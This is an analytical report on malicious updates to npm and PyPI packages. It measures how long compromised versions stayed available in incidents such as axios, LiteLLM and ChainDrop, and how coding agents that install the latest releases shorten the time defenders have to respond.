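# Short exposure windows: AI agents, malicious software updates and the time left to respond

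## How a new software version reaches a machine, and where the time to stop it goes

A software package is reusable code that one programmer publishes and others build into their own programs. Programmers get most packages from a package registry, a public server that anyone can download them from. The big registries each serve mainly one programming language, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI (the Python Package Index) for Python. Web applications routinely include hundreds of npm packages, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), and PyPI (2025) counted more than 3.9 million new files and 130,000 new projects in one year.

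This arrangement also lets someone who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials upload a malicious version of a trusted package, which machines around the world will fetch as an ordinary update. Researchers and registry staff often find and remove such a version within hours. The exposure window is the time between upload and removal, when anyone can install it. Coding agents do a growing share of the installing. These are AI systems that write and run code and can install packages without a person approving each step.

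### From the maintainer's upload to the user's machine

Suppose a maintainer publishes version 2.4.1 of a small JavaScript library to npm. Until recently, anyone could install it seconds later. In July 2026, GitHub, which owns npm, began scanning each new version before release, which typically takes about five minutes and sometimes fifteen or more (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). The scan can lead to a block or a manual review. Otherwise, version 2.4.1 becomes available to everyone.

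Whether a project picks up a new version depends first on its manifest, the file that lists the packages it needs. An entry can name one exact version or a range. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026), a study of how coding agents choose versions, gives the example of the Python library requests. The entry "requests==2.31.0" accepts only that version, while "requests>=2.31.0" also accepts any later one. Given a range, the package manager (the program that downloads packages, such as pip or npm's command-line tool) normally takes the newest version that fits. A fresh install can therefore bring in code published the same day, without anyone deciding to update.

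A lockfile records the exact version of every package in a project. According to npm's *package-lock.json* documentation, later installs will then produce an identical set, regardless of newer releases. A project whose lockfile lists 2.4.0 stays on 2.4.0 until a person or an update bot changes the file. The risk therefore comes from updates rather than from every install. If an update picks up a malicious version before it is removed, the lockfile records that version, and colleagues' installs repeat it.

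Many installs have no such protection. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) estimated that 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a popular Python library for calling language models, fetched the latest version. The estimate compares about 119,000 downloads during an attack with the package's usual rate of about 1,700 a minute. It is rough because it compares part of one day with a weekly average, and because one busy build server can account for many downloads.

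Most of the packages in a lockfile are transitive dependencies, which nobody on the project chose but which the project's direct dependencies need, either themselves or through other packages. Packages usually accept a range of versions for their own dependencies, so an application that names exact versions of its direct dependencies can still receive new code through transitive ones. A single version deep in the dependency tree can therefore affect many projects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested an optional rule in pnpm, an alternative package manager for npm packages, that blocks releases with weaker publication records than earlier ones. Of the 1,000 most-downloaded npm packages, 16 would not install, and in 15 of those cases the blocked release belonged to a dependency. A single version of semver, a library for handling version numbers, caused 14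 of the 16 failures. That version was harmless, but a malicious one in the same position would spread through the same dependencies.

The last step is to run code from the package. An npm package may include install scripts, which run automatically during installation. Before the summer of 2026, npm ran the scripts of every direct and transitive dependency by default, although, as *npm's defaults are bad* (2026) points out, very few packages need them, mostly those that compile native code. The rival tools pnpm and Bun already blocked these scripts. In July, npm 12 began blocking them too, unless the project explicitly allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Python has a similar problem because pip runs a package's setup file when it builds the package from source.

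Blocking install scripts targets malicious code that runs during installation. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found that 94.4% of the malicious PyPI packages it examined acted at install time and 4.2% when a program imported them. The split may differ for poisoned updates to trusted packages, because most malware on PyPI arrives as new packages. Attackers can also adapt by having their code run when a program first loads the package. On a developer's laptop or a build server (a machine that assembles and tests software after each change), that may be a minute after installation, when the tests start. Whether it runs at installation or at loading, the code has the rights of whoever started it, and on both kinds of machine those rights often extend to passwords and publishing keys.

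### The timeline of a bad release

Now suppose that a thief published version 2.4.1. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that William Woodruff, who has worked on PyPI's security features, divides such attacks into preparation, a window of opportunity, detection, disabling of the package and remediation. A defender's time to respond starts at publication. Detection happens when a scanner, a researcher or a user whose machine is malfunctioning notices a problem. Removal happens when the registry stops serving the version, often by quarantining the suspected package, which blocks it while staff examine it. Clean-up follows and has no fixed end, because deleting a file from the registry doesn't delete it from laptops that already have it, and stolen passwords still work until somebody changes them.

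The removal delay, D, is the time from publication to removal. It consists of the time to detect and the time to act, which different people control. By PyPI's account, the two were almost equal in the LiteLLM case, with 1 hour 19 minutes to the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes to quarantine. The detection was partly luck, because a bug in the malware crashed the machines it ran on, as Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes.

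Registries tend to publish figures for the second part only. In 2025, PyPI handled 66% of malware reports within four hours of receiving them and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days. Santos-Grueiro measured the whole of D by reconstructing 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, at most 2.5 days. The sample covers only documented attacks, so it leaves out any that nobody has found yet.

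For the user, the corresponding measure is the adoption delay, N, which is the time from a version's publication to its installation by that user. A bad version reaches the user only if N is shorter than D. Suppose the malicious 2.4.1 appears at 10:00, a researcher reports it at 11:30 and the registry removes it at 13:00, so that D is three hours. A build server that makes a fresh install at 10:20, without inspecting the code, has an N of 20 minutes and gets the malware. A developer who updates at 16:00, also without inspecting the code, would have had an N of six hours, but gets 2.4.0 because the registry no longer offers 2.4.1.

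The rule also gives a rough probability. If a machine makes a fresh install every T hours, on a schedule unrelated to the attacker's, N is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and T. The chance that N is shorter than D is therefore D/T, or 100% if T is no longer than D. If D is three hours, a weekly update has a 1.8% chance of installing a given bad release, a nightly build has a 12.5% chance, and an hourly build is certain to install it. Halving D would halve the first two figures but would not help the hourly build, which benefits only once D drops below an hour. An attacker who knows when the nightly builds run can do better than chance.

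For a malicious release to harm a machine, N must be shorter than D, the project's version range must allow the release, and something must run the release's code. D can be longer for some users because many organisations install from mirrors, which are servers that copy a registry's contents and may keep a version that the registry has deleted. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* identified over 4,500 malicious packages on the major mirrors of PyPI.

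### Why npm and PyPI do not wait

In *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, Paterson (2026) distinguishes publication, when the maintainer sends a release to the registry, from distribution, when the registry starts serving it to the public. On npm and PyPI, distribution follows publication within minutes at most, which Paterson calls a historical accident.

The difference in speed between Linux distributions and language registries is an accident of who tests the packages. A Linux distribution is a complete operating system assembled from thousands of packages that have to work together, so somebody must test the combination before it ships, which takes time. The language registries left that job to each project, whose lockfile records a combination that worked. With no team approving combinations, there was no obvious point at which to hold an upload. Programmers then came to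 rely on the speed. One reader who replied to Brockmeier's article described adding a feature to a library, publishing it and using it in another project straight away, sometimes through a chain of three or four packages. Woodruff agrees that instant distribution is a problem but thinks it would be hard to take away now that it is the norm.

Debian, a Linux distribution, first puts a new package into a branch named "unstable". The package moves to "testing" after two to ten days, depending on the urgency of the upload, provided that it builds on every required type of processor, does not stop other packages from installing and introduces no new release-critical bugs. Fedora's *Updates policy* has a similar rule for its stable releases. Updates spend seven days in a testing area, or fourteen for critical packages, unless enough testers vote them through sooner. These rules exist mainly to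 catch breakage. The wait can also help against malicious updates, but only if somebody looks at the package during that time.

### When a coding agent does the installing

Bagmar and Saraf (2026) observe in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* that a developer who installs a package by hand types its name and may notice something odd, whereas a coding agent installs it without that person's involvement. Agents also tend to install the newest version. Sharma and colleagues gave two agents programming tasks that never mentioned a package. In the 61 runs where an agent declared the expected npm or PyPI package, it never chose an outdated version, mostly because the install commands it used fetch the latest release. That is a small sample of very popular packages, but it means that N for a bad release can be as short as the wait until the agent's next task. Agents also increase the number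 of installs, particularly where each task starts in a clean environment. One fresh install a day, at a random hour, has a 12.5% chance of landing in a three-hour window; with ten a day at independent random hours, the chance that at least one does is 74%. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by agents. A person may well review a pull request, but by then the agent may already have installed the package and run it.

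### The patch window runs the other way

Adding an hour to N, the wait before installing a new version, makes a user safer if that version is malicious and less safe if it fixes a security flaw. When maintainers disclose a flaw and release a fix, users of the old version remain exposed until they install the new one. The time from disclosure to installation is called the patch window, and waiting lengthens it.

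A malicious version is typically available for hours, while an ordinary flaw sits in published code for years before anyone announces it. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) reports a median of about 71 months from the first vulnerable version to publication of the vulnerability. After disclosure, every attacker can find out where to look. A version's age alone is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

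Many organisations are exposed both because they adopt some new versions quickly and because they leave other software out of date. Half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of release, according to Datadog's *State of DevSecOps*, yet Datadog also puts the median dependency at 278 days out of date, 63 days more than a year earlier. The first figure is a share of organisations and the second is a median across dependencies, so both can hold if a company updates a few packages within a day and leaves hundreds of others untouched for months.

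Agents show the same split. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, both agents named an old release from memory in every run that involved GitHub Actions, an automated build service where no install command looks up the newest version. On Maven, a registry for Java, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 19 of 30 runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 6. Their proposed remedy, YUL, blocks an agent from writing any dependency entry that excludes the latest release. This helps with the patch window but is a poor remedy for the exposure window, because a new malicious version will be the latest release. Debian's waiting period has the opposite fault of delaying security fixes. Its documentation warns that "testing" has "the worst security update speed" of the three branches and advises against using it where security is a concern.

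A package manager cannot use a higher version number to distinguish a fix from an attack, and checks on how a release was published can also misclassify it. For example, a maintainer published a semver security fix by hand, without the signed build record that earlier releases carried, and pnpm rejected it as a "possible package takeover".

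## How long malicious versions stayed available in real incidents

In the best-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026, the removal delay D was mostly between 15 minutes and a little over four hours. Security companies' scanners often flagged the malicious version within minutes. Much of the remaining time went to confirming the alarm and getting it to someone who could remove the version.

### Axios: flagged early, removed after three hours

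Axios is a JavaScript library for sending web requests. In March 2026 an attacker posing as a company founder invited its lead maintainer to a fake video meeting, tricked them into installing spyware and stole their npm credentials. On 31 March the attacker published two malicious versions, 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC and 0.30.4 at about 01:00. npm removed both at 03:15, so the first was available for just under three hours and the second for about two and a quarter. These times come from the maintainer's post-mortem, reproduced in *Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026), a post to a security mailing list.

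The six-minute detection time reported for this attack is for plain-crypto-js, a package that both malicious axios versions listed as a new dependency. Its install script fetched the malware, and the axios versions contained no malicious code of their own. The attacker published the harmful version of plain-crypto-js at 23:59:12, and the security company Socket flagged it at 00:05:41, about 16 minutes before axios 1.14.1 came out. It was then an obscure package with a name resembling a well-known one. The advisory database described in GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* gains about 18 malicious npm packages a day, so one more would hardly have stood out. Still, if npm had removed plain-crypto-js within those 16 minutes, installs of axios 1.14.1 would have failed instead of fetching malware.

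According to the maintainer, outsiders first detected the compromise of axios itself at about 01:00, some 39 minutes after the first bad version was released. Sonatype's *Axios Compromise on npm Introduces Hidden Malicious Package* says the company flagged it at 01:04, which it describes as "within minutes". That is true of version 0.30.4, but 1.14.1 had been out for 43 minutes. Another alert came from a tool that Joe Desimone built in an afternoon three days earlier, as he describes in *How we caught the Axios supply chain attack*. The tool ran on a laptop at the security company Elastic, compared each new version of the 15,000 most-downloaded packages with the previous one, and used a language model to check whether the changes looked malicious.

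People spent the next two and a quarter hours dealing with several problems at once. They wanted to be sure before calling one of npm's most popular packages malicious. Desimone thought the alert was a false positive and rechecked it several times. Varun Sharma (2026) recounts in *Behind the Scenes* that staff at StepSecurity, another security company, confirmed their own scanner's finding and then searched social media and competitors' blogs to see whether anyone had already reported it.

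Desimone's email to npm's security address bounced and npm's reporting portal returned an error, so Desimone posted on X, hoping to reach a human. At first Desimone also treated the attack like an ordinary security flaw, which researchers keep quiet about until a fix is ready. That is the wrong approach when machines are installing malware every minute. StepSecurity's staff tried to warn users on axios's GitHub page, but the attacker also controlled the maintainer's GitHub account and deleted the warnings about 20 times, by Varun Sharma's count, before GitHub suspended the account.

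A second axios maintainer noticed the deletions and began contacting npm at 01:38. This maintainer could not lock out the hijacked account because it had more rights, according to Datadog's *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026). The lead maintainer first responded at 04:08, after the versions were gone. The longest stretch was therefore the 97 minutes between the first contact with npm and the removal. In Datadog's timeline, npm removed the versions at about 03:40 instead of 03:15, which would make that stretch longer. On either timeline, instant detection would have shortened a window of about three hours by roughly 40 minutes.

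### Attacks on Telnyx, Nx and chalk

About half of the LiteLLM window also fell after the first report. Three days later the same group poisoned Telnyx, another Python package, and that window lasted longer even though PyPI had automated quarantine. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and those reports can trigger a quarantine without a decision by staff. The Telnyx quarantine came nearly two hours after the first report, presumably because that report didn't carry enough weight by itself.

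In August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, a set of tools for building JavaScript projects. The attack became known as s1ngularity, after the name of the public GitHub repositories where the malware uploaded victims' data. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, written for Nx, reports that the attack lasted four hours. According to StepSecurity, the first malicious version appeared at 22:32 UTC on 26 August, and a GitHub user posted the first public warning about two hours later, at 00:30. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* reports that npm removed the versions at 22:44 local time, or 02:44 UTC.

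The attackers' token still worked, and seven minutes after the warning they published two more versions. The token had leaked through a flaw in one of Nx's automated GitHub workflows. Safety notes that the researcher Adnan Khan posted about that flaw on 21 August, five days before the first malicious version. Nx tried to undo the change that introduced the flaw the next day, but the flawed workflow remained accessible. D starts at publication, so it excludes this earlier period.

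In September 2025, an attacker phished one npm maintainer and published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages, which together have more than 2 billion downloads a week. The malware redirected cryptocurrency payments in any web application that loaded it. GitHub says roughly two hours passed before "the community caught them and npm pulled them", but it doesn't separate the time to detection from the time to removal.

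### Nx Console: a short window and a large breach

Editor extensions are add-ons for the programs in which developers write code, and many update themselves. On 18 May 2026 an attacker published a malicious version of Nx Console, a VS Code extension with more than 2.2 million installations. The usual figure for its exposure window is 18 minutes, from 12:30 to 12:48 UTC. OSV's *CVE-2026-48027* (2026), the public vulnerability record, matches this figure but dates the attack to 19 May.

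Nx's own post-mortem, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Nx Console V18 95 0 Postmortem*, gives a shorter time of about 11 minutes "until we patched it" on Microsoft's Visual Studio Marketplace. On Open VSX, a second marketplace, it gives about 36 minutes. The 11 minutes may measure the time until a clean version was released, and the 18 minutes the time until the malicious one was removed.

Estimates of the number of victims vary far more. Microsoft first counted 28 installs, but Nx's chief executive, Jeff Cross, later said there may have been more than 6,000, according to StepSecurity (2026). Even the higher figure is under 0.3% of the extension's installations. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, reports that the extension updated itself on a GitHub employee's machine during the 18 minutes and stole the employee's credentials. GitHub disclosed the next day that attackers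 had copied about 3,800 of its internal code repositories.

A malicious version that is available only briefly can reach fewer machines, but it can do just as much damage to each one. Machines that update automatically can install it before it is removed, even when removal takes only 11 or 18 minutes.

### Worms: hundreds of windows in one attack

The attackers had obtained the Nx Console credential a week earlier, during a wave of the package worm Mini Shai-Hulud. A package worm is malware that steals publishing credentials from the machine where it is installed and uses them to infect other packages. Mini Shai-Hulud is named after Shai-Hulud, a 2025 npm worm that hit more than 780 packages, according to Varun Sharma.

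According to Nx, the Mini Shai-Hulud wave of 11 May 2026 began when an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. An Nx contributor lost a credential after running an install in an unrelated project at 20:43, so at least one malicious version must still have been available 77 minutes after the last upload. The project was configured to wait seven days before installing new versions, but the setting evidently did not take effect. Socket's *Active Supply Chain Attack Compromises @antv Packages on npm* (2026) reports that another wave hit the @antv family of packages eight days after the TanStack attack.

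The ChainDrop worm of 4 August 2026 shows how much D can vary within one attack. Likhith (2026) reconstructed its spread for StepSecurity in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, using npm and GitHub records. The attacker took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with over 150 million weekly downloads, and used the project's own release system to publish a malicious version at 09:35 UTC. Three minutes later the worm appeared in another owner's package. StepSecurity's scanner flagged the releases within minutes of publication, but the first public alarm was a GitHub issue opened at 10:17, titled "[URGENT] Repository compromised".

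npm started removing versions at 10:39 and restored a clean version of keyv at about 11:15. Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026) lists 11 malicious releases from the maintainer's own packages, and eight of them were still the default download at 11:16. One package in that group, cacheable-request, had been up for only 28 minutes when npm removed it. At the other extreme, malicious versions of packages from the companies Picsart and Deliveroo, which the worm had published at around 10:35, were still the default download at 18:10. In one attack, D thus ran from under half an hour to more than seven and a half hours. npm had begun scanning new versions before release the previous month, yet these versions got through.

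Published counts of ChainDrop's reach run from 434 to 2,251, mostly because some count packages and others count versions. The worm often republished dozens of old versions of the same package, so the version count grew much faster than the package count. The "over 1,300" in CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) refers to package versions. HOL's *Keyv Supply Chain Attack* gives 434 packages and 1,381 versions. By 18:10 on the day of the attack, Likhith had counted 444 packages and 2,212 versions. Integrity360's *ChainDrop the Keyv and Cacheable npm supply chain attack* reports 452 packages and 2,251 versions.

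All these counts come from outside the affected project. Volunteers had been compiling a list on keyv's GitHub page, but the maintainer's account and repositories later went offline. The package count of about 450 is the better guide to how many publishers and projects were affected, but someone checking a lockfile needs the full list of versions.

### How the time divides

The table below splits each exposure window at the first alarm, meaning the first public warning or the first report to the registry. The axios and keyv times are approximate.

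| Incident | Publication to first alarm | First alarm to removal | Total (D) | Known reach | Who raised the alarm | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx packages (s1ngularity), August 2025 | 1 h 58 min | 2 h 14 min | 4 h 12 min | Eight packages | A user, on GitHub | StepSecurity; Safety |
| chalk and debug, September 2025 | Not separated | Not separated | About 2 h | Packages with over 2 billion weekly downloads | "The community" | GitHub |
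| LiteLLM, March 2026 | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 32 min | 119,000 downloads | Users; PyPI received 13 reports | PyPI |
| Telnyx, March 2026 | 1 h 45 min | 1 h 57 min | 3 h 42 min | Not counted | PyPI's trusted reporters | PyPI |
| axios, March 2026 | 39 min | 2 h 15 min | 2 h 54 min | Package with over 100 million weekly downloads | Security companies | Solar Designer; Sharma |
| TanStack (Mini Shai-Hulud), May 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | At least 1 h 17 min | 84 versions of 42 packages | Unknown | Nx |
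| Nx Console, May 2026 | Not separated | Not separated | 11 or 18 min; 36 min on Open VSX | Possibly over 6,000 installs | Unknown | ThreatCluster; OSV; StepSecurity |
| keyv (ChainDrop), August 2026 | 43 min | 57 min | 1 h 40 min | About 450 packages in the whole attack | A GitHub issue | Likhith; Integrity360 |

Five of these windows can be split into the time before and after the alarm. The time after the alarm made up between 47% (LiteLLM) and 78% (axios) of the total. If somebody had raised the alarm at the moment of publication in all five cases, and everything afterwards had taken just as long, D would still have been between 57 minutes and two and a quarter hours. A build server that makes a fresh install every hour would then have been certain to install four of the five malicious versions and would have had a 95% chance of installing the fifth.

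Faster removal alone would not have been enough either. Even if the registries had acted immediately on the first alarm, the windows would have lasted between 39 minutes and two hours, because it took that long for anyone to raise it. Getting D down to a few minutes requires both an automatic detector and a registry willing to block flagged versions before a person has checked them. Desimone's tool produced no false alarms over its first weekend, but a few days of data are weak evidence of how often such a detector would block a legitimate release.

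In every incident where the source of the first alarm is known, the alarm came from outside the registry. Some detections also depended on the malware causing obvious problems, as when the LiteLLM code crashed victims' machines. The first-alarm column therefore partly reflects how careful the attackers were, and a less noticeable attack on the same package could have lasted longer.

The figures for how widely the malicious versions spread are much less reliable than those for how long they stayed available. LiteLLM is the only case in the table for which the registry itself counted downloads of the malicious versions. For axios, sources disagree even on normal weekly downloads, which Datadog puts at over 3 million and Varun Sharma at over 100 million. Neither figure measures how many machines downloaded a malicious version during the three hours it was available.

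### Larger sets of attacks

William Woodruff reviewed ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025. Eight of them had a window of opportunity of less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026). *On dependency cooldowns* (insanitybit, 2025), a critical reply to Woodruff, quotes his further finding that a two-week wait would have avoided all but one of the attacks.

Woodruff's windows differ slightly from D. According to Brockmeier's article for LWN, they run from the start of the exploitation phase until security companies or other researchers detect the attack, so they leave out the time needed for removal. Woodruff also chose only ten attacks, all of them well known, so they are not a random sample. Even in a random sample of that size, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

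Santos-Grueiro's dataset is larger and has a stricter rule for inclusion. An attack qualifies only if an advisory or post-mortem names the malicious versions and attributes them to a maintainer's stolen credentials or publishing token. Santos-Grueiro found 12 such attacks in public write-ups, ten on npm and two on PyPI, from the JavaScript package eslint-scope in 2018 to axios. The attacker had only a publishing token in half of them and the maintainer's whole registry account in the rest. For attacks that hit many packages, such as the Shai-Hulud worms, Santos-Grueiro included only one or two packages each, so the dataset contains 41 malicious releases of 15 packages.

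The registries no longer serve these releases, so Santos-Grueiro worked out from advisories and post-mortems when each one was removed. The removal time is exact for 17 releases and inferred for three. For another 20, only the latest possible time is known, and for one the time is unknown. Because some of those 20 may have been removed earlier, the median of 3.1 hours online could be somewhat too high.

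That median also gives extra weight to attacks with many releases. The attack on the packages coa and rc accounts for nine of the 41 releases and s1ngularity for eight, and registries tend to remove an attacker's releases together. Counting attacks instead of releases avoids this problem. Every malicious release was gone within a day in 10 of the 12 attacks, and within a week in 11. In the attacks on eslint-config-prettier and @rspack/core, two JavaScript development packages, at least one malicious release stayed up longer than a day.

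The agreement with Woodruff's review is weaker support than it would be if the two sets of attacks didn't overlap. Both include chalk and debug, as well as the 2024 attack on the Python package ultralytics. GitHub's review of 21 widely reported attacks from 2018 to 2026 also found that most malicious versions were short-lived, but it shares several more attacks with Santos-Grueiro's set.

Counting only attacks that used stolen credentials leaves out some of the largest recent ones. ChainDrop began when an attacker made keyv's release system publish the malware, and the TanStack attack also went through the project's automated publishing. Malicious versions published this way carry the same signed build record as genuine ones. Varun Sharma lists a missing record among the signs that exposed the axios attack, so attacks that include the record could take longer to spot. Scanners still flagged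 ChainDrop within minutes, but its malware was a large, heavily disguised file, which is suspicious in itself.

Santos-Grueiro also assembled a much broader collection from GitHub's advisory database, with 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages from April 2023 to September 2026. Long delays are more common in this collection. An advisory appeared within a day of publication for 76% of the versions, within a week for 83% and within 30 days for 90%, leaving more than 400 versions without one for at least a month. Some of these delays overstate how long the versions were available, because GitHub often publishes an advisory after npm has removed the package. Even so, the data suggest that the famous attacks, which lasted a few hours, had shorter windows than average.

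### xz and the attacks that nobody has timed

The best-known exception to these short windows is the backdoor in xz, a small compression library included in most Linux systems. In *Patch fast let it bake*, Heffner describes how someone using an invented identity helped with the project for two to three years, earned the right to publish releases, and then hid a backdoor in test files. The backdoor affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. In March 2024, a Microsoft engineer found the backdoor almost by accident while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual.

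The two to three years of preparation do not count towards D. The exposure window began with the first backdoored release in late February 2024 and lasted about five weeks, roughly 270 times Santos-Grueiro's median. xz was therefore a long-dwell attack, one that stays undetected for weeks or months and so outlasts any usual waiting period. It is in Woodruff's review but not in Santos-Grueiro's dataset, because the attacker had not stolen anyone's credentials.

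If the backdoor had not slowed down logins, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer, and it would then be missing from Woodruff's review. Every figure for D comes from an attack that somebody found, so the data contain too few attacks that took a long time to detect. This selection bias is strongest for recent attacks.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose attackers publish two malicious versions on the first day of every month for a year, and people find one of each pair within a day and the other after nine months. A researcher who reviews the year on 31 December will know of all 12 versions that were found quickly but only three of the slow ones, those from January, February and March. The researcher will conclude that 80% of attacks end within a day, when the true share is 50%.

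Waiting helps with attacks that are detected late, but not with those that are never detected. If the same researcher looked again the following autumn, all 24 attacks would have surfaced and the estimate would be right. A dataset that goes back to 2018 is less affected by late detection than a review of the past two years, although seven of Santos-Grueiro's 12 attacks date from 2025 or 2026.

A second bias is that the documented windows mostly come from popular packages, which are watched more closely. Desimone's tool monitored only the 15,000 most-downloaded packages, partly to save money and partly because attackers were most likely to target them. When a package has millions of users, someone is also more likely to notice a crash or an odd network connection. A typical lockfile also lists many packages that few people watch, and for those the median window is probably longer than three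 hours.

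## Measuring how quickly AI agents install and pass on software

An organisation has little influence over the removal delay, D, but it can measure its own adoption delay, N, without waiting for an attack. An agent that installs new versions without inspecting them will install a malicious one as quickly as a harmless one, so the organisation can measure how long its agents take to install ordinary releases.

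No study of agents appears to have published this measurement. Researchers have instead looked at which versions agents choose, how many packages they install and, in one experiment, how soon the first machine ran a newly published package.

### Matching installs to publication times

The best record of installation times is usually the log of a registry proxy, a server inside the organisation through which its machines download packages. Other records supply information missing from this log.

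| Record | What it provides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Registry proxy log | Time, package, version and machine for each download | Misses installs from a machine's own cache |
| Process log on the machine | The install command, its start time and the program that started it | Often lacks the version, because the command didn't name one |
| Build server log | Installs during automated builds and tests | Often kept only for a few weeks |
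| Lockfile history | Exact versions, including transitive dependencies | Dates the saved change, which comes after the install, and misses packages that an agent tried and dropped |

npm's public record of a package lists a publication time for each version, and PyPI lists an upload time for each file. It is safest to copy that time on the day of the install, since a registry that removes a malicious version may also remove its record. npm scans versions before releasing them, so if the time it lists is the upload time, the version only became installable about five minutes later. That delay matters when N is measured in minutes.

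Suppose the registry lists version 3.2.0 of a library as published at 10:05 UTC, and the proxy log records an agent's machine downloading it at 10:50. N, the time from publication to download, is 45 minutes.

Averaging this figure over all installs would be misleading. If a library releases one version a year and an agent installs the latest version every day, the average age of the installed version is about six months. The agent then looks very cautious, even though it installs every new release within a day. The calculation should therefore start from releases, using the time each machine first installed each new version of a package that the organisation uses. It should also count versions that a machine never installed, because leaving them out makes the machine look faster than it is.

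The result is a distribution to compare with D. If 200 new versions came out in a month and a machine installed 30 of them within three hours, its chance of installing a malicious release with a three-hour window is roughly 15%. This assumes malicious releases are spread across packages and times much as ordinary releases are. An organisation should also calculate the delay until the first install on any of its machines, since one infected machine may be enough for a breach.

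### Telling an agent's install from a person's

A package manager usually runs the same way whether a person or an agent starts it, but the two can be distinguished by what launched it. Operating systems record which program launched which. If a person types an install command, the chain runs from the terminal to a shell (the program that reads typed commands) and then to the package manager. If an agent issues the command, the agent's program appears earlier in the chain.

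The chain is ambiguous when an agent works inside a code editor, because the person's commands and the agent's may both descend from the editor. When an agent submits code and a build server installs the packages later, the chain does not lead back to the agent at all. Attributing the install then requires tracing the build to the change that triggered it and checking who wrote that change. Giving each agent its own account and proxy credentials is simpler, because the proxy log then distinguishes agents from people.

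The agent's own software can also record installs. Claude Code lets users attach a program, called a hook, that runs before the agent carries out an action. Sharma and colleagues used a hook to block outdated versions, but a hook could also log each install command and its time. A log of commands alone would miss cases where an agent writes a dependency directly into the manifest and installs it later.

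Some installs will still be hard to classify as human or agent, such as when an agent proposes a command and a person approves it with a click. A separate category for these is better than counting them as human, because a quick approval may add only seconds to N.

### What shortens the delay

An agent that starts each task in a fresh environment without a lockfile installs a new release at its next task. Agents often create new projects, which start without a lockfile. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found that much of the variety in the packages agents added came from a few pull requests that set up whole projects and added many dependencies at once.

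The wording of the install command also matters. Both agents in Sharma and colleagues' tests used commands that fetch the latest release by default, and when working in Go they asked for it explicitly. Across all six package systems in those tests, Claude Opus 5.5 declared an outdated version in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. Most of these cases came from GitHub Actions, where both agents wrote a tag such as "v4". The owner of an action can point that tag at new code at any time, and the next run will fetch it, so N can be very short even when the declared version looks old. Studies should therefore measure what a machine downloaded rather than what its manifest declares.

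When a build fails, an agent may install other versions of the software until one works. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tasks, DeepSeek tried successively older releases of the language Kotlin until one worked with an old version of Java. An agent that starts with an old version could just as well try the latest one next. The manifest keeps only the version that worked, although the machine may have run code from every version the agent tried.

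Retrying the same command adds little risk because the attempts come close together. An install run once a day has a 12.5% chance of falling within a three-hour exposure window, and making ten attempts over ten minutes raises that chance only to about 13%.

Running agents in parallel raises the chance of exposure much more. Suppose 20 agents each make one fresh install a day, at independent random times. Each agent's N is unchanged, but the chance that at least one of them installs within the three hours is 93%, and the first install comes after 69 minutes on average. If all 20 install at nine every morning, the chance falls to 12.5%, but a bad release available at that time reaches all of them at once.

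*How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports figures from the security company Bloom Security, which counted agents' installs at dozens of large organisations. An agent installs between 0.3 and 1.2 packages a day, depending on its type. The average machine runs three agents, which together install about 70 packages a month. Developers' machines run five or more agents, which together can install nearly 350 a month. Adebayo also gives a rate of two to three direct installs a day for developers' machines, or at most 90 a month. The two figures for developers' machines agree if the daily rate is per agent rather than per machine.

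These counts exclude transitive dependencies, so the number of packages that reach a machine is higher. But 350 installs spread across many packages give far less exposure to any one bad release than 350 installs of the same package. Bloom's data come from a company with a commercial interest in the problem, and they do not measure delays.

An agent's install affects the machine it works on, but once its change is merged into the main project, colleagues' machines and build servers install the new version too. Getting a person to approve the merge may take longer than D, but if software merges the change as soon as the tests pass, the delay is only as long as the tests take.

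### Update bots as a baseline

Automated updating is older than coding agents. Dependabot, GitHub's update bot, checks a project's dependencies on a schedule and opens a pull request when it finds a newer version. *Automating Dependency Updates in Practice* (2022) examined 540,665 of these pull requests in 1,823 projects. Projects had set 56.2% of their configured checks to run daily, and automatic tools merged 8.17% of the pull requests, according to *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026), which cites the earlier study as He and colleagues (2023).

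Projects merged about 70% of ordinary updates, half of them within 0.18 days (a little over four hours) of the bot opening the pull request. N includes this merge time plus the wait for the bot's next check, up to 24 hours if it checks daily.

A human decision four hours later would usually come too late to protect the build server. About 71% of the pull requests had results from automated tests, and testing an update normally means installing it, so N ends for the build server when the tests start. With a coding agent, N typically ends before the pull request exists.

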